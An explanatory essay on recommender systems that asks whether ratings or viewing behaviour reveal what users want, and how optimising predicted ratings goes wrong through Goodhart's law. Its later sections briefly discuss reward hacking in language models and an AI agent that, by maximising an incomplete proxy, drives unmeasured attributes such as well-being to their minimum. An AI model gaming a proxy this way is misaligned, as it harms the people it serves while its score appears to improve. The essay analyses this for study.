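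People watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they were only asked about, and 3.0% of the films they were recommended. Reminding people that a film exists therefore explains only a small part of the effect of recommending it. When people had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them more certain and moved their expectations towards MovieLens's prediction. Recommendations also led people to look up more details about the film, which moved their expectations further in the same direction.

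So people treated a prediction based on other viewers' ratings as information about how much they would enjoy a film. Moving towards the prediction makes a person's expectations more accurate only if the prediction is better than their own guess, and for someone with unusual taste it may not be. Comparing expectations with the ratings people give afterwards wouldn't fully show whether the prediction helped, because seeing a prediction pulls those ratings towards it. A fairer test would hide the prediction from some users, ask how much they expect to enjoy the film, let them watch it, and compare their ratings with both the prediction and their expectations.

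### Products with a shared standard of quality

Taste matters less for some products. Almost everyone wants a car seat that protects a child in a crash, and a printer that keeps jamming is bad for every buyer. Researchers can compare ratings of such products with independent test results.

In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared average Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. The two sets of scores agreed poorly, and Amazon's averages didn't predict resale prices either. Among products with similar test scores, expensive ones and premium brands had higher user ratings. Many averages were also based on too few ratings to be informative, but shoppers relied on them heavily.

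In published replies, other marketing scholars questioned whether Consumer Reports scores are the right standard. Buyers may care about looks, or about how a product holds up in their own kitchen, and testers must decide how to weight each feature. If buyers and testers value different things, a weak correlation doesn't show that buyers rated badly. The objection is weaker against the resale prices, since those depend on what other buyers will pay. The objection also makes the comparison less useful for judging a recommender, because laboratory tests don't measure private utility.

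Hui and colleagues estimate that 25 sales are enough to identify a good eBay seller, which seems to contradict the Amazon results, but the estimate comes from their model rather than an outside test of the sellers. The online shoppers they surveyed thought a good experience with a good seller was about 10 percentage points less likely than eBay's ratings suggest at face value.

Such a bias does limited damage if good and bad sellers still get different ratings. Suppose 98% of a good seller's ratings are positive, compared with 90% of a bad seller's. Both look excellent, but over 100 ratings the good seller would get about two complaints and the bad one about ten, so a platform that knows the usual rate can usually tell them apart.

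### Showing ratings from similar people

Most of this evidence compares ratings with other ratings. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, instead measured whether ratings helped people choose something better for them. The 2,279 people they recruited online could take a guaranteed £2.50 or attempt one of two pop-culture quizzes that paid according to how well they did.

In one version of the experiment, the same quiz was easier for everybody. In the other, people under 30 tended to earn more from one quiz and people over 50 from the other. Some participants chose a quiz without seeing ratings. Others took part one after another in groups of 30 and saw the average rating each quiz had received from earlier members of their group. The researchers looked mainly at the last 15 people in each group, who saw averages based on the most ratings.

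In an experiment where people chose between quizzes, ratings raised average earnings by 14% when one quiz was better for everyone, and the share of people who picked that quiz rose from 32% to 73%. When the better quiz depended on age, ratings produced no detectable average gain. The experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 10% or more, so ratings may still have helped a little.

But ratings did affect who earned more. For each extra star in favour of the young people's quiz, young participants earned £0.77 more and older participants earned an estimated £0.19 less, though the second figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect. People could only see ratings from earlier members of their own group, so if the first few were young, their ratings could steer everyone after them towards the young people's quiz, which was the wrong choice for the over-50s.

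Missing or insincere ratings are an unlikely explanation. Among participants who took a quiz, 97% rated it, and they gave about half a star more for each extra pound they earned. Their ratings reflected their own results, but the average combined ratings from people for whom different quizzes were better.

Showing people only the ratings from their own age group fixed much of this. The last 15 participants in these groups earned 13% more than those who saw ordinary averages. A simple algorithm that recommended a quiz based on a person's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk did about as well, and 91% of people followed its advice. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five didn't raise earnings.

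Age worked as a filter because the researchers had chosen quizzes that divided people by age, and had left out everyone between 30 and 50. Wallisch and Whritner found that neither age nor gender made much difference to how much viewers agreed about films, although their sample had relatively few older people. A film site would therefore probably not help its members much by showing them the average rating from people their own age. It would have to use past ratings to find viewers with similar tastes, which is hardest for new members and for people with unusual tastes.

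## If people rate one thing highly and watch another, which do they want?

People's ratings and viewing habits can disagree even when both are sincere, because the film they enjoy most may not be the one they are gladdest to have seen. Customers of a DVD rental service put off watching serious films they had ordered. Twitter users slightly preferred the posts the site's ranking algorithm picked for them, except for political ones. Whether ratings or behaviour is the better guide depends on what "want" means, and more data on either won't settle that.

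### One documentary, one comedy

Suppose a Netflix member watches a documentary about a famine, gives it five stars, and puts it back on their list with two more by the same director. In the next six months they watch none of the three, but they watch a comedy six times despite giving it only three stars.

If private utility means enjoyment at the time, the comedy is probably better for this member, and the ratings put the two films in the wrong order. The replays don't prove this, because a documentary can be gripping once and leave little reason to watch it again, and the comedy may be on in the background while the member cooks.

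If private utility means what the member chooses, the comedy has the higher utility by definition. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked (Ashton and Franklin, 2022, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*). Choosing the comedy on six evenings shows a revealed preference, while a star rating is a stated one.

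If private utility means what the member endorses on reflection, the ratings may be exactly right. They might think about the famine for years and forget the comedy by morning. Here are some made-up values for v, on the same scale as the stars:

| Meaning of v | Documentary (rated 5) | Comedy (rated 3) | Are the ratings biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment while watching | 3 | 4 | Yes, by +2 and −1 |
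| What the member chooses | Left on the list | Watched six times | Yes, the order is wrong |
| What the member is glad to have seen | 5 | 3 | No |

Whether the ratings are biased depends on what they should measure. Netflix's executives criticised the star ratings for failing to match what members watched or enjoyed. But if ratings should measure what members later endorse, the stars could be accurate and the viewing record misleading.

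### Serious films wait longer

The member's choices also conflict with each other when they put a documentary on a list and then leave it there. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, compared these two kinds of choice at Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted. On the most popular plan, they paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three discs at home for as long as they liked, and got the next film on their list whenever they returned one. The data covers 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

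The researchers expected people to put off "should" films, which mostly offer long-term benefits, in favour of "want" films, which mostly offer immediate pleasure. To place films on this scale, they used a survey in which 145 Americans had scored films from 1 to 7 as "shoulds" and again as "wants", and subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. The survey covered only 500 of the 17,258 films in Quickflix's catalogue, so they estimated scores for the full catalogue from each film's genre, age, classification and other recorded facts, which explained 44% of the variation in the surveyed scores. The most extreme "should" was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning war documentary from 1942, and the most extreme "want" was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

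Customers kept a film for 12 days on average. When a film was one standard deviation closer to the "should" end, they kept it about 2% longer, or roughly six hours. The gap between extremes was larger, with customers predicted to keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17%, or 1.5 days, longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*.

Customers also changed their minds about which film to watch first. The researchers found 11,964 cases in which a customer had ranked one film above another and might have had both at home at once. When the higher-ranked film was more of a "should" than the other, customers returned the two in reverse order 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% when it was less of one. The gap was 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for differences between customers and in the films' lengths. The effect is small, and most reversals must have had other causes. The estimate may be too low,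 because some customers had probably finished the first film before the second arrived.

Milkman and colleagues attribute the pattern to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. "Should" films were less popular, and allowing for popularity hardly changed the result, which counts against the explanation that people keep films they love for longer, to watch again or lend to friends. Another possibility is that people sensibly keep a serious film ready for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it. But the delay shrank with experience. For a customer who had rented one standard deviation more films than average, the 2% fell to about 1.3%. The researchers argue that people wouldn't have learned to avoid the delay if it had been useful, though experienced customers may instead have become better at predicting their moods.

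The researchers also asked 121 people who had once returned such films out of order why they did it. The "want" film was more appealing when the time came for 64.5% of them, 31.4% were saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4.1% had held on to the "should" film because they liked it so much. The most common answer mostly restates that people changed their minds, without explaining why.

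With genre and other facts held constant, the study found no significant relation between a film's average user rating and either its "should" score or how long people kept it. It therefore doesn't show that people overrate "should" films. It does show that choices made for later differ slightly from choices made for now. Calling that difference a bias assumes that the earlier choice better reflects what the person wants. Someone who orders a war documentary on Monday and watches an action film on Friday has made two choices, and both are revealed preferences.

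### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) treats the preferences people hold on reflection as what they want. It describes a user as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one that thinks ahead. In one example, a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and hopes the host won't refill it, but a host who judges by the guest's behaviour will refill it anyway.

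Their model of a visit to a platform works like this:

1. Each item the user views is worth a on average to the reflective self, and costs W, the value of doing something else with the time.
2. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
3. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness. A hooked user moves on to the next item without deciding to, so the reflective self can stop only when an item fails to hook.
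4. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if it expects to come out ahead.

An average visit therefore has 1/(1 − q) wanted items followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, which gives

utility = (a − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, a is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Engagement | Utility |
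|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stays away | | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would see steady progress until the user quit, and couldn't tell this apart from a real improvement. If it found content that kept the reflective self interested for 14 items instead of 10, with no moreishness, visits would again last 14 items, but utility would be 7 instead of 1.

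Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose a rises with p, so that a = 1.5 + 0.5p. Utility then climbs to about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and visits last about 11 items. A platform that maximises engagement raises p to about 0.9, where visits last between 19 and 20 items and utility has fallen back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more tempting to keep watching, or last longer and give less value per item. Padding can therefore harm users even if they never act on impulse. If the time each tutorial takes is worth 1 to the user, ten tutorials worth 1.5 each give a net utility of 5, while twenty padded ones worth 1.2 each give 4 and take twice as long.

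Maximising engagement works well if nothing is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and a always stays within β of some typical value a₀, the user loses at most

2βT + α(a₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of a visit with the content that is best for them. With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, a₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss is at most 0.48 out of a utility of about 5.

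The model shows that even a platform that aims only to benefit its users could make them worse off by treating behaviour as preference. However, it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and it gives the impulsive self's pleasure no weight. If each unwanted item brought pleasure worth 1.2, the four unwanted items at p = 0.8 would add 0.8 to the total instead of subtracting 4, so the longer visit would be an improvement by the standard of enjoyment.

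### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by engagement signals, such as the predicted chance that a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

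The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author seems angry | +0.47 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

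Across all tweets, the algorithm did very slightly better than date order at showing people what they said they wanted, but on political tweets it did worse. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a platform that judged by time spent would not have noticed the problem. If v means enjoyment, the result is mixed, since the algorithm's tweets left readers both happier and angrier.

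Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's set of about 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mainly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's choices.

People's stated preferences therefore aren't simply a more high-minded version of their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Perhaps people favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. However, the 20 tweets were a narrow selection, and the algorithm had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts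 from opponents if they had been shown more. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ten coins for an ideal feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the same conflict in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but they didn't react to the high-quality sources' posts significantly more often.

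The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers wanted to interview people with a gap and excluded the four who had none. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since people only had to react to some low-quality news and later give that category no more than one coin. The two tasks used different posts, so a single eye-catching headline could have produced a gap.

In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Most aimed for balance and accuracy, and their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants were generally happier with their own versions. One said in the survey that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar ones.

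Kim and colleagues used invented people so that participants would feel less pressure to look good, but this also meant the study no longer asked what participants wanted for themselves. Someone may think a young conservative ought to read fact-checks without wanting to read any, just as the Netflix member may think a famine documentary deserves five stars without wanting to watch it. Two participants wanted to build trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. So people who sincerely say they prefer accurate news may still not rate accurate posts highest.

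### Behaviour or ratings?

The first argument for trusting behaviour over ratings is that watching a film takes an evening, while giving it five stars takes a second, so someone who keeps choosing comedies has given up time for them. People also watch far more than they rate, which leaves more evidence of what they want. And because others usually can't see what they watch, they have little reason to choose films that make them look kind or cultured. Researchers often assume that behaviour is an accurate measure. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the usual tests of recommenders treat behaviour as the truth about users' satisfaction.

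But people may keep watching because the next video starts by itself and stopping takes effort. They can also choose only from what is on offer. And because people click before they see the content, a click on a misleading headline shows what they hoped for rather than what they got. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) write in *The Inversion Problem* that recommenders predict clicks, although the goal is to identify preferences.

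More data doesn't help if it is about the wrong thing. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. Software trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about reactions. The argument is plausible, though Lerman doesn't measure how far it holds on any particular platform.

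The case for ratings is that people give them after watching, when they have had a moment to think. Someone who sat through a dull film to find out how it ended can express regret by giving it one star, but their viewing record looks the same as for a film they loved.

When people rate a film, though, they may be thinking about the wrong thing, such as how important the subject is or what sort of person likes such films. Ashton and Franklin note that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can influence them. A rating given right after a film also comes too early to show whether someone will be glad a month later to have watched it. And people may rate a film highly without wanting another like it soon, as when a member gives five stars to a documentary about famine but doesn't want to watch a second one tomorrow.

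Past choices are better evidence of what someone will choose tonight, but ratings are probably better evidence of what they will be glad to have seen, because people give them after watching the film. Neither measures enjoyment directly. The two are most useful together when they disagree, because the disagreement shows that the platform has to decide whether to recommend what people will choose or what they will be glad to have seen.

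### Guilty pleasures

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin call these meta-preferences and sort them into four kinds:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of their own taste | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Disapproves of their own taste | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

The comedy's three stars and six viewings fit at least two explanations. It might be a guilty pleasure that the member enjoys enough for five stars but may mark down out of embarrassment. Or the member may find it mildly funny and easy to watch when tired.

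People can disapprove of a taste without wanting to lose it, and many are fond of their guilty pleasures. But some want their tastes to change, like one of the two researchers, who dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. A member who hopes to develop a taste for documentaries might welcome a recommender that keeps suggesting them, while one who gave them five stars out of respect would find the suggestions tiresome.

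Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender needs information about people's meta-preferences to distinguish a welcome change of taste from manipulation. They admit that this wouldn't fully protect people, since a recommender might also change their meta-preferences. The philosopher Etienne Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2025) that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as how they behave.

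Another problem for revealed preference is that choosing can itself make people feel guilty, proud or anxious. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that this makes choices an unreliable guide to welfare. Suppose watching the comedy is worth 7 to someone and the documentary 5, but guilt about picking the comedy reduces its value to them by 3. They pick the documentary, since 5 is more than 4. If a friend had put the comedy on, they would have felt no guilt and had the full 7. Their choice was sensible, but it doesn't show which film they would have liked better.

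Bernheim and colleagues tested their approach on economic choices, including decisions about redistributing money, not on films. They recommend combining evidence from choices with people's reports of how they feel.

### Does satisfying a preference make someone better off?

Everything so far assumes that people would benefit if a platform could find out what they really prefer and give it to them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) object that researchers have never properly defended this assumption. The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate people's preferences and use them to find good items, which treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have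 since contradicted.

The justification fails if behaviour or ratings don't reveal what a person prefers, or if satisfying the preference doesn't benefit them. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from a research centre at Berkeley, summarises an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, which argues that we can't tell what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

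Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* applies the criticism to a man scrolling through social media. He prefers to keep scrolling, but this may have no place in his idea of a good life, and his preference may rest on false beliefs. Using ratings instead of behaviour would help with the first objection, since he could rate the scrolling poorly, but not with the second. Someone who believes a documentary's bad medical advice may give it five stars and still endorse it a month later, even though following the advice left them worse off. None of the three meanings of v would reflect that harm, at least until the person found out.

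Platforms have a reasonable defence. Nearly everyone would rather browse a list based on their tastes than a random one, and a platform can help someone choose between two comedies without a theory of the good life. If it ignored both what people do and what they say, it would have to use its own idea of what is good for them, and many users would trust that even less.

But this defence supports only a modest claim, that recommenders help people find things they are likely to choose or rate highly. Khosrowi and Beck call for research that would ground recommenders better in theories of welfare, and they don't conclude that recommenders are useless. Until then, a platform that claims to make its users better off needs evidence beyond its success at predicting their ratings or viewing.

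## What goes wrong when a platform picks the highest predicted rating?

A platform that always recommends the item with the highest predicted rating tends to pick overrated items, because an item reaches the top partly by being good and partly through errors that raise its predicted rating. If the errors are small and evenly spread, users still get much better items than they would by chance. They can do far worse if a few items are badly overrated, or if ratings leave out something they care about. These problems can arise even if sellers and users don't change their behavior in response to the recommendations.

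### Errors that change the order

Suppose a member rates serious films too high and silly ones too low, because of who might see the scores, and the recommender predicts those ratings exactly:

| | Private utility | Audience effect | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3.2 | +1.0 | 4.2 |
| Comedy | 3.9 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| Thriller | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

The platform recommends the documentary, which is worth 3.2 to the member, instead of the comedy, which is worth 3.9, so the member loses 0.7. A better model wouldn't help, because the predictions already match exactly what the member would post. If the documentary weren't in the catalogue, the platform would recommend the thriller, which is still worth 0.3 less than the comedy. These numbers are invented, because the best evidence on audience effects comes from ratings of freelancers and Airbnb hosts rather than films.

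What matters is how one item's error compares with another's. Write e for the gap between predicted rating and private utility, so that r̂ = v + e. If the platform picks item A when item B is the best, A's predicted rating must be at least as high as B's:

v(A) + e(A) ≥ v(B) + e(B)

Rearranging gives a limit on the loss:

v(B) − v(A) ≤ e(A) − e(B)

In the example, the limit is 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4, and the actual loss is half that. If a generous member adds half a star to every rating, both errors rise equally and the ranking stays the same. The formula also implies that if no error is larger than ε in either direction, the user never loses more than 2ε. With errors of up to a quarter of a star, the loss is at most half a star, even in a catalogue of millions.

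Random noise in ratings mostly averages out in training, except in the model's estimate of an individual member's tastes, which is based on far fewer ratings. Errors that many raters share, such as extra stars for worthy subjects or the enthusiasm of an album's first fans, don't average out, and the model learns them as if they reflected quality. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people doesn't remove these errors, so they remain in the predictions the platform uses to choose recommendations.

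### The best of a hundred

Even if these lasting errors average zero across items, the top item's rating will usually be too high. To see by how much, suppose that the utility of a catalogue's items for one person is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the lasting errors are independent of utility and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75.

1. The variance of the predicted ratings is 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625, so their standard deviation is 1.25.
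2. The correlation between rating and utility is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.
3. Utility accounts for 1 ÷ 1.5625 = 64% of the variance in ratings. An item with rating r̂ is therefore worth 0.64 × r̂ on average, and error makes up the rest.
4. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The top rating is therefore about 2.51 × 1.25 = 3.13, and the item that has it is worth about 0.64 × 3.13 = 2.01. The truly best item is worth 2.51.

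The same calculation for other catalogue sizes gives:

| Items | Top rating | Utility of the top-rated item | Utility of the best item | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 4.81 | 3.08 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

A random item is worth 0 on average, so following the ratings captures 80% of the possible gain at every catalogue size. The loss and the benefit both grow with the catalogue, but slowly. In a large catalogue of N items, the top rating grows roughly as √(2 ln N), a formula that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies to choosing by an imperfect measure.

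Under these assumptions, choosing by even a poor measure is better than choosing at random. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, describe the metrics behind the most popular recommenders as only weakly correlated with what users care about. If the correlation were 0.2, the top-rated of 100 items would be worth about 0.50, a fifth of the value of the best one.

Ratings are a worse guide to utility among the top-rated items than across the whole catalogue. In the example, the correlation between rating and utility falls from 0.8 overall to about 0.48 in the top tenth and 0.38 in the top hundredth. The top items have similar ratings, so most of the differences in their utility come from things the ratings don't capture. A platform that measures its accuracy on random items will therefore overestimate how well it can rank the few it shows.

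*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' rule can correct for some of this. Suppose a well-known film has a predicted rating of 2.0 with a typical error of 0.25, while a new film has a predicted rating of 2.5 with a typical error of 1. With utility distributed as before, the best estimate is 2.0 ÷ (1 + 0.25²) = 1.88 for the well-known film and 2.5 ÷ (1 + 1²) = 1.25 for the new one, so the well-known film should rank first. The penalty term in matrix factorisation has a similar effect on items with few ratings.

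But if every item's error has the same spread, the correction lowers all the estimates in proportion and doesn't change their order. The platform also has to know how large the errors are, and asking people to rate things twice reveals only random errors.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen:

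- In regressional Goodhart, choosing items with high scores also means choosing items with lucky errors, as with the best of a hundred.
- In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores belong to unusual items, for which the ordinary relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
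- In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims exploit the measure.

A platform can run into the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law just by choosing from a fixed catalogue. It runs into the causal kind when it starts changing the catalogue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that longer answers to questions may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, so favouring length produces longer answers that are no better. A streaming service could make the same mistake if it commissioned longer films because its best-rated ones are long. The adversarial kind requires people who know how the platform uses ratings and respond to it.

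The invented member from the start, whose tastes gave a documentary 4.3 stars, can illustrate the extremal kind. That member's vector was (0.8, −0.5), so the model adds 0.8 stars for each unit of seriousness, and the documentary had one unit. Suppose the catalogue also contains a film that scores 2.5 for seriousness but is otherwise the same. The model predicts

r̂ = 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 + (0.8 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 5.5

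This is above the top of the scale, so the platform ranks the film first. But the member may never have rated anything as serious, and might find it unbearable. The model has extended a straight line beyond the data it learned from. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same problem arises in training language models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the scoring model learned from. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because things change abruptly outside the familiar range.

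*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional errors, and that any natural definition that includes them is very broad. Distinguishing regressional from extremal errors is useful for a recommender because regressional errors like those in the calculation above make the top recommendation less good than it looks, while an extremal error can make it worse than a random choice.

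### A few very large errors

The calculation for the best of a hundred depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution has heavy tails if very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose 100 films have normally distributed utility and perfectly accurate ratings, except that one film, chosen at random, is rated 5 standard deviations too high. The correlation between rating and utility is about 0.9, higher than the 0.8 in the earlier example. But the overrated film has the highest rating about 99% of the time, because it would have to be exceptionally bad for another film to outrank it. The film the platform recommends therefore has an average utility close to 0, compared with 2.01 when every film's rating had a moderate error.

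If errors are normally distributed, a very high predicted rating usually belongs to a good film with a moderate error in its favor, because a huge error is even less likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error may be the most likely explanation, and higher ratings give more reason to suspect one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze this problem for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). In one case, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection for a high score becomes stricter, the average value of the goal rises at first, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection. This happens even when the errors' standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's. As a rough guide for errors like these, they suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking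 the top 49% of candidates, and that picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the goal a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the error's, and the harm then began only when they kept about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, most of the highest-scoring candidates are outstanding and the measure works very well.

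Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, even though the measure becomes almost useless for ranking the top candidates. They call this benign. In their strong version, selection drives the goal to its minimum, as in their example where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates. A film site would have this problem if the most overrated films were dull ones on important subjects.

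El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that adjusts its suggestions to a user's feedback, while the user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the recommender with a test that underestimated how strongly past suggestions affect the user. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction, the same as in the example with normal errors, where following the scores captured 80% of the possible gain. But here the version with the highest score gave the user a satisfaction of 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best version gave. The researchers don't offer this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the top-scoring version can be a poor choice even when scores correlate strongly with satisfaction.

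Star ratings offer some protection, because an error on a five-star scale can't exceed four stars. True power laws are more plausible for measures without an upper limit, such as views or total watch time. But even a small error can determine which item ranks first if it is large compared with the differences between items. If most films are worth between 3 and 4 stars to someone, a film overrated by 1.5 stars will probably come top.

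### What ratings leave out

So far the problem has been that a rating gets an item's overall value wrong. A measure can also leave out some of the things that make up that value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI agent that works for a person who cares about several attributes of the world. The agent's goal, or proxy, covers only some of them. They assume that:

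- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy increases with each attribute it covers;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to increase one that counts.

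That may not be a disaster, since the gains could outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Given compactness, they prove that optimising any incomplete proxy will push the person's utility below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help make compactness hold, because each extra unit of a measured attribute brings less benefit while the losses elsewhere continue.

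Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares to 100 or less. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Some made-up values, with 0 as the lowest possible level, show what happens:

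| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy helps at first, because the platform starts with too little revenue and engagement quality. Past the best balance, raising it further lowers total utility. The platform would see its score more than double while total utility fell from 18 to 14.1.

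In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. The theorem predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible. If the platform in the example had started with 2 of everything, optimising the proxy would have raised total utility from 8 to 14.1. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail there too.

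Neth proposes a simpler test. Fully optimising a proxy will leave people worse off than they are now if the proxy omits an attribute so important that every state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition because, with no diversity, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, which is less than the starting 18. Fully optimising any proxy that ignores diversity will therefore leave people worse off.

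A list of films can suffer in the same way, because a star rating describes one film and leaves out how well it goes with the others on the list. The ten highest predictions for a member who likes war documentaries may all be war documentaries, which makes a dull list even if every prediction is accurate. But the theorem's conclusion is strong largely because its agent can keep moving resources around, whereas a platform choosing from a fixed catalogue can do no worse than the worst list that catalogue allows. A star rating is also broader than revenue or clicks, since people can base it on anything they care about.

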